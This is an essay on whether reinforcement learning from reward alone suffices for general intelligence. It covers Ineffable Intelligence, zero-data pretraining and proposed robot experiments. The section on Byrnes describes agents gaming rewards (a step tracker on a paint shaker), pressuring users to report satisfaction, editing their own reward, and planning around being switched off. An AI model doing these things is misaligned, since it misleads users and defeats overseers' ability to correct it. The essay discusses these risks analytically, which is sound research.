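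Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that one can treat the user's feedback as the agent's only real reward, and the signals as an intrinsic reward that the agent constructs to earn it. This resembles the outer and inner searches in the worm experiment. In another footnote, they write that the reward-is-enough hypothesis may cover environments that contain people and rewards based on human feedback. That makes the hypothesis easier to confirm, since a chatbot trained on its users' ratings would now seem to count, even though it is very different from a machine that learns to talk in order to collect pebbles.

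### Byrnes on steering such an agent

Byrnes, who complained in 2021 that the hypothesis conflated evolution with lifetime learning, agrees that agents of this kind will probably become very powerful. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he disputes that users could steer them.

Byrnes's first worry is that the agent may earn the reward in unintended ways. Suppose a fitness assistant's reward is the number of hours its user sleeps plus the number of thousands of steps on the user's tracker. A day with 8 hours of sleep and 10,000 steps earns 18. The assistant could instead attach the tracker to a paint shaker, which is one of Byrnes's examples. If the tracker then records 60,000 steps, the day earns 68 with the same sleep. After a complaint, the upper level might cut the weight on steps to a tenth, but the day with the paint shaker would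 still earn 14, compared with 9 for the day of real steps. Byrnes argues that a better way of choosing between reward functions doesn't help if every available function rewards something harmful. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward has the same problem, because the assistant could earn more by pressuring the user to report being satisfied.

His second worry is that an agent may not pursue its reward at all. A planning agent judges its plans by an estimate of future reward, as Dreamer's critic does, and this estimate can be wrong about situations the agent has never met. Like Turner, Byrnes points to people who refuse addictive drugs. Some people with alcoholism even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward. We approve of this in people, but an engineer whose agent edited its reward could no longer predict what it would try to do. In a comment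 under the post, Byrnes says his argument doesn't depend on whether the agent thinks about reward explicitly, so it would still apply if Turner is right that reward is usually not the target.

Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. But they argue that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. If a machine started making too many paperclips, they say, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They also expect real experiments, such as drug trials, to slow any runaway improvement.

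Byrnes accepts that trial and error will keep working for a while. Engineers can switch the agent off, change the reward and start again. He thinks this will fail once an agent plans well enough to work around being switched off, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Rewarding the agent only for results within the next hour might prevent that, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

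Nobody has built an agent capable enough to settle this disagreement. Byrnes seems too confident that such an agent would only pretend to be kind, since he admits that he may have misread a brief proposal and that a solution probably exists. But he does raise a difficulty for anyone testing the hypothesis. He thinks today's language models are reasonably kind because they copy their behaviour from people. Training an agent without human text would give the cleanest test of whether reward is enough, but it would also remove what Byrnes regards as the main safeguard in current systems.

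### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver officially left DeepMind in January 2026 and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that his friend Geordie Rose, an entrepreneur, had set up in November 2025. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. This was the largest seed round ever in Europe. A seed round is normally the first and smallest investment in a new company.

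The company's stated aim, as quoted by The Decoder, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Instead of starting from a huge collection of human text, it plans to use reinforcement learning, with agents that learn by trial and error inside world models, simulations of how the world responds to their actions. Silver told WIRED that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided a wonderful shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves are like a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, success would be a breakthrough on the scale of Darwin's, with one law to explain all intelligence as his explained all life.

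Silver himself has said, with Sutton, that earlier agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. The plan has to overcome this difficulty, so much will depend on where its simulations come from. A world model that an agent learns from its own experience contains no more human knowledge than that experience did. If engineers build a simulated world by hand, they decide which objects and problems it contains, as OpenAI's designers did when they gave the hiders boxes they could lock.

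In June 2026, Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* described Silver's company as having "grand ambitions and no product" and reported its deal for computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September the company took on six senior people as "cofounders", four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, and declined to say more about them. By early October 2026 it had apparently published no results, so it has not yet provided evidence for or against the hypothesis. The size of the investment mostly reflects Silver's record with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which already counted in the hypothesis's favour.

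### An interpretation and a prediction

The 2021 hypothesis is hard to refute because it is a claim about how intelligence "can be understood". A squirrel's behavior, for example, can be matched to a reward after the fact. Burying nuts prevents hunger, chasing another squirrel for fun improves climbing, and doing nothing all afternoon saves energy. Roitblat's charge of vagueness applies to anyone who chooses the reward this way.

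The explanation can be tested if the reward is named first, as it was for the bluffing squirrels. If squirrels bury nuts only because they have learned that this keeps them fed, a young squirrel given unlimited food from birth should not bury any. If it does, a defender of the hypothesis can say the reward is reproductive success instead, but that is a different explanation with its own tests, such as whether squirrels bury fewer nuts in places without winters.

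The learning conjecture is easier to test because it predicts what machines will do. But an experiment can refute it only if the researchers decide before training which reward the agent will get, what counts as a rich environment, and which tests will measure the agent's abilities.

### Nine letter robots

Suppose a laboratory trains nine letter robots with the same learning program and computing power, and without any human data. Three receive a reward of 1 for each letter they deliver, three for each hour their battery stays more than half full, and three for each pebble they drop in a tray. Silver and colleagues use a charged battery and a collection of pebbles as examples, so they could hardly object to these rewards afterwards.

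One robot of each kind trains in an empty corridor, one in a furnished building with doors, stairs and a lift, and one in the same building during working hours, when it is full of clerks. After training, each robot is tested on 20 tasks for which it was never rewarded. These might include finding a trolley it saw the day before, following spoken directions, or opening a stiff door after watching a clerk do it.

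If the hypothesis is right, changing the reward should make only a small difference, and changing the building should make a large one. The scores below are invented, and each is the number of tests passed.

| Invented scores that support the claim | Empty corridor | Furnished building | Building full of clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for letters | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| Rewarded for battery charge | 3 | 7 | 14 |
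| Rewarded for pebbles | 1 | 9 | 20 |

The average rises from 2 in the corridor to 8 in the furnished building and 17 among the clerks. The averages for the three rewards are between 8 and 10. A robot that collects pebbles has learned to follow directions about as well as one that delivers letters, presumably because the clerks know where the pebbles are.

| Invented scores that undermine it | Empty corridor | Furnished building | Building full of clerks |
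|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for letters | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| Rewarded for battery charge | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rewarded for pebbles | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Here the clerks helped only the robot whose job already involved them. The battery robot may have learned only to sit next to the charger. These scores would still fit the weaker claim that some reward can produce each ability, but they would mean that an ordinary reward is not enough.

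If all nine robots passed three tests or fewer, the result would provide little evidence about the reward, because the learning program might be too weak to benefit from any of the buildings.

Training the same robot twice can give different results, as it did with the simulated humanoids, so each of the nine numbers should be an average over several runs. If two runs of the same robot often differed by six points, the gap between 14 and 20 in the first table could be due to chance. A robot may also have skills that it can't easily use elsewhere. The hide-and-seek agents built shelters in their own game but did poorly on a building test. The laboratory should therefore give each robot a little time to learn each test, and compare it with a robot that has had no previous training.

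OpenAI researchers ran part of this experiment in their hide-and-seek work, but apart from curiosity, the only rewards they tried came from contests between two teams. Rewards as different as letters, batteries and pebbles would be a much stronger test of the claim.

### Taking away human data

To test what reward alone can do, a laboratory also has to keep out human knowledge, which can enter through the text a model reads, its training environment, the reward, and even the learning program's settings.

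*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) goes unusually far in this direction by training two neural networks without any real-world data. Both start with random settings. The first network, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. Each program, when run, produces a string of bytes, or numbers from 0 to 255. The second network, the learner, practises predicting the next byte, as a language model predicts the next word.

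The generator learns by reinforcement, so it needs a reward. Cowsik and colleagues first thought of rewarding strings that the learner found hard to predict, but a string of random bytes is as hard to predict as possible and the learner gains nothing from it. They settled on rewarding strings that build on what the learner has been managing to learn. As a simplified example, suppose the learner has only two adjustable numbers, and since halfway through its training the first has changed by 3 and the second has not changed.

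- A string with a useful pattern would push the first number by 1, and scores 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3.
- A string of random bytes would push only the second number, by 5, and scores 3 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0.
- A string the learner has already mastered would push neither, and also scores 0.

They then tested the learner on real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its errors fell steadily as they used more computing power C, roughly according to

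L = E + A C^(−α)

where L is the average error, E is the level below which the curve never falls, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each type of data. When the researchers picked programs from a fixed distribution instead of letting the generator adapt, the learner improved much more slowly. This fits a prediction by Silver and Sutton that any fixed way of making artificial data would soon fall behind the agent learning from it.

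Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* reports that the generator came up with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and that the training helped a model later learn faster from real data. It also reports the researchers' warning that the method can't teach a system facts about reality without exposing it to reality. A network trained this way may become good at noticing repeating patterns, but it can't learn that the French for "dog" is "chien".

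The experiment is good evidence that a system can develop some general skill at prediction without human data, but much weaker evidence that reward is enough. The learner was trained by prediction and never received a reward. The generator did, but its reward measured the learner's progress, which is far closer to rewarding intelligence than a reward for collecting pebbles is. Cowsik and colleagues chose that reward after trying several others on a small scale. They also used English text and DNA to choose settings such as each network's learning rate, although they never trained on either. They acknowledge these small leaks, which show how hard it is to remove human data completely.

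Other work uses "zero data" or "data-free" more loosely. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, a language model competes against itself to improve without new data, but the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had already learned from human text. *Absolute Zero* aims to improve the reasoning of large language models without using human-written questions and answers. Neither could show what reward does for a system that starts from nothing. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that self-play improves a model only if the model can learn something from the data it generates, which is the problem the random bytes posed for the generator.

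AlphaProof would be a good candidate for a stricter experiment. The human proofs were only about 0.1% of the total, but they may have mattered far more than that share suggests, because a program that can't yet prove anything gets no reward to learn from. Researchers could test this by retraining it from scratch with 10,000 human proofs, with 100, and with none. If it ended up equally strong each time, the human proofs only saved time. If it learned nothing without them, reward was not enough for AlphaProof, even though it later found many proofs by itself.

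Language needs a different setup, because an experiment can remove human text without removing people. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that its experience includes humans. One test would put a robot with no language among people who talk, and reward it for letters. A harder test would leave a group of robots alone in a rich world to see whether they invent a language. Byrnes notes that small groups of humans can invent grammatical languages from scratch, so the harder test is not unreasonable, although those humans had brains shaped by evolution and the robots would not.

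### Abilities that the world demands and agents lack

Experiments on people could show whether a building full of clerks requires language, which experiments with the nine robots can't. Suppose human messengers deliver 100 letters a day there. The laboratory then asks them to work without one ability at a time, and they deliver 5 a day blindfolded, 60 without speaking or listening, and 98 without watching how their colleagues do the job. By this measure the building requires sight and language but hardly any imitation, and the laboratory knows this before training any robots.

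A robot that learned only from deliveries might deliver 95 letters and understand speech, as the hypothesis predicts. It might instead deliver 95 without understanding a word, for instance by working out from the clerks' movements where everyone sits. High reward in that building would then not require language, and the messengers would have used it only because that is how people do the job. Or the robot might deliver 55 and understand nothing. It would then have failed to learn an ability it needed to deliver more, which would count against the learning conjecture but not against the claim that high reward requires language.

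The figure of 60 letters may overstate what someone without language could do, because messengers who stop talking can still read the names on doors and think in words. The measure is still better than deciding that an environment is rich because it looks complicated.

### When excuses run out

When an agent fails a test like this, defenders of the conjecture can blame the environment, the amount of computing power or the algorithm. Any of these explanations could be correct and should be considered, but at some point each should no longer be accepted.

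The environment is the easiest to check. Once the messengers have shown that the building rewards language, and both sides have accepted it before training, nobody can reasonably say afterwards that it wasn't rich enough. Someone could still object that it contained no easy first steps, like the berry forager's forest. That may be true, but they would be conceding that a rich world is not sufficient and that someone has to arrange it.

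Computing power is a fair excuse for as long as more of it helps. Suppose that the share of letters a robot fails to deliver follows a curve like the one that Cowsik and colleagues fitted, with invented values:

failures = 20% + 60% × C^(−½)

The robot fails with 80% of the letters when C is 1, 50% when C is 4 and 26% when C is 100, but its failure rate will never get below 20%. If human messengers fail with 5%, more computing power won't close the gap unless the curve changes, as it sometimes does. The hide-and-seek seekers learned to ride boxes long after the previous new strategy had appeared, and anyone who had stopped the training in between would have missed it. A flat curve is still a good reason to doubt the excuse, and the defenders should be able to say how much more computing power they want and what they expect it to do.

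A poor algorithm is the hardest explanation for a failure to rule out. Silver and colleagues said in 2021 that the right algorithm may not have been discovered yet, so the next one might succeed however many have failed. One useful check is to train the same network with human data, such as recordings of clerks talking. If it then learns to understand speech, the network is capable of the skill, and it failed because it was trying to learn from deliveries alone.

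Repeated failures should still lower people's confidence in the conjecture, by an amount that depends on how likely they thought success was. Suppose someone initially thinks the conjecture is as likely to be true as false, and that a serious attempt has a 20% chance of success if it is true and none if it is false. They should put the probability that it is true at about 25% after five independent failures and about 10% after ten. Someone who gave each attempt only a 1% chance of success would still put it at about 47% after ten failures. But that person has given up most of the conjecture, which is about what powerful learners will do in practice. Ten attempts with nearly the same algorithm would also be weaker evidence than ten independent ones, because they would probably fail for the same reason.

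In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton say that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a powerful enough foundation for agents that learn mainly from experience. This makes it harder for Ineffable Intelligence to excuse a lack of results by saying it is waiting for a discovery than it was under the 2021 paper, though Silver and Sutton set no date for building such agents.

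The company could make its work informative by announcing its rewards, its environments and the human data it has used before it reports what its agents can do. A private company has little reason to do this, and it might never publish a failure. If it began training its agents on human text first, that would be informative even without a published result, because few people have a stronger reason than Silver to avoid it.
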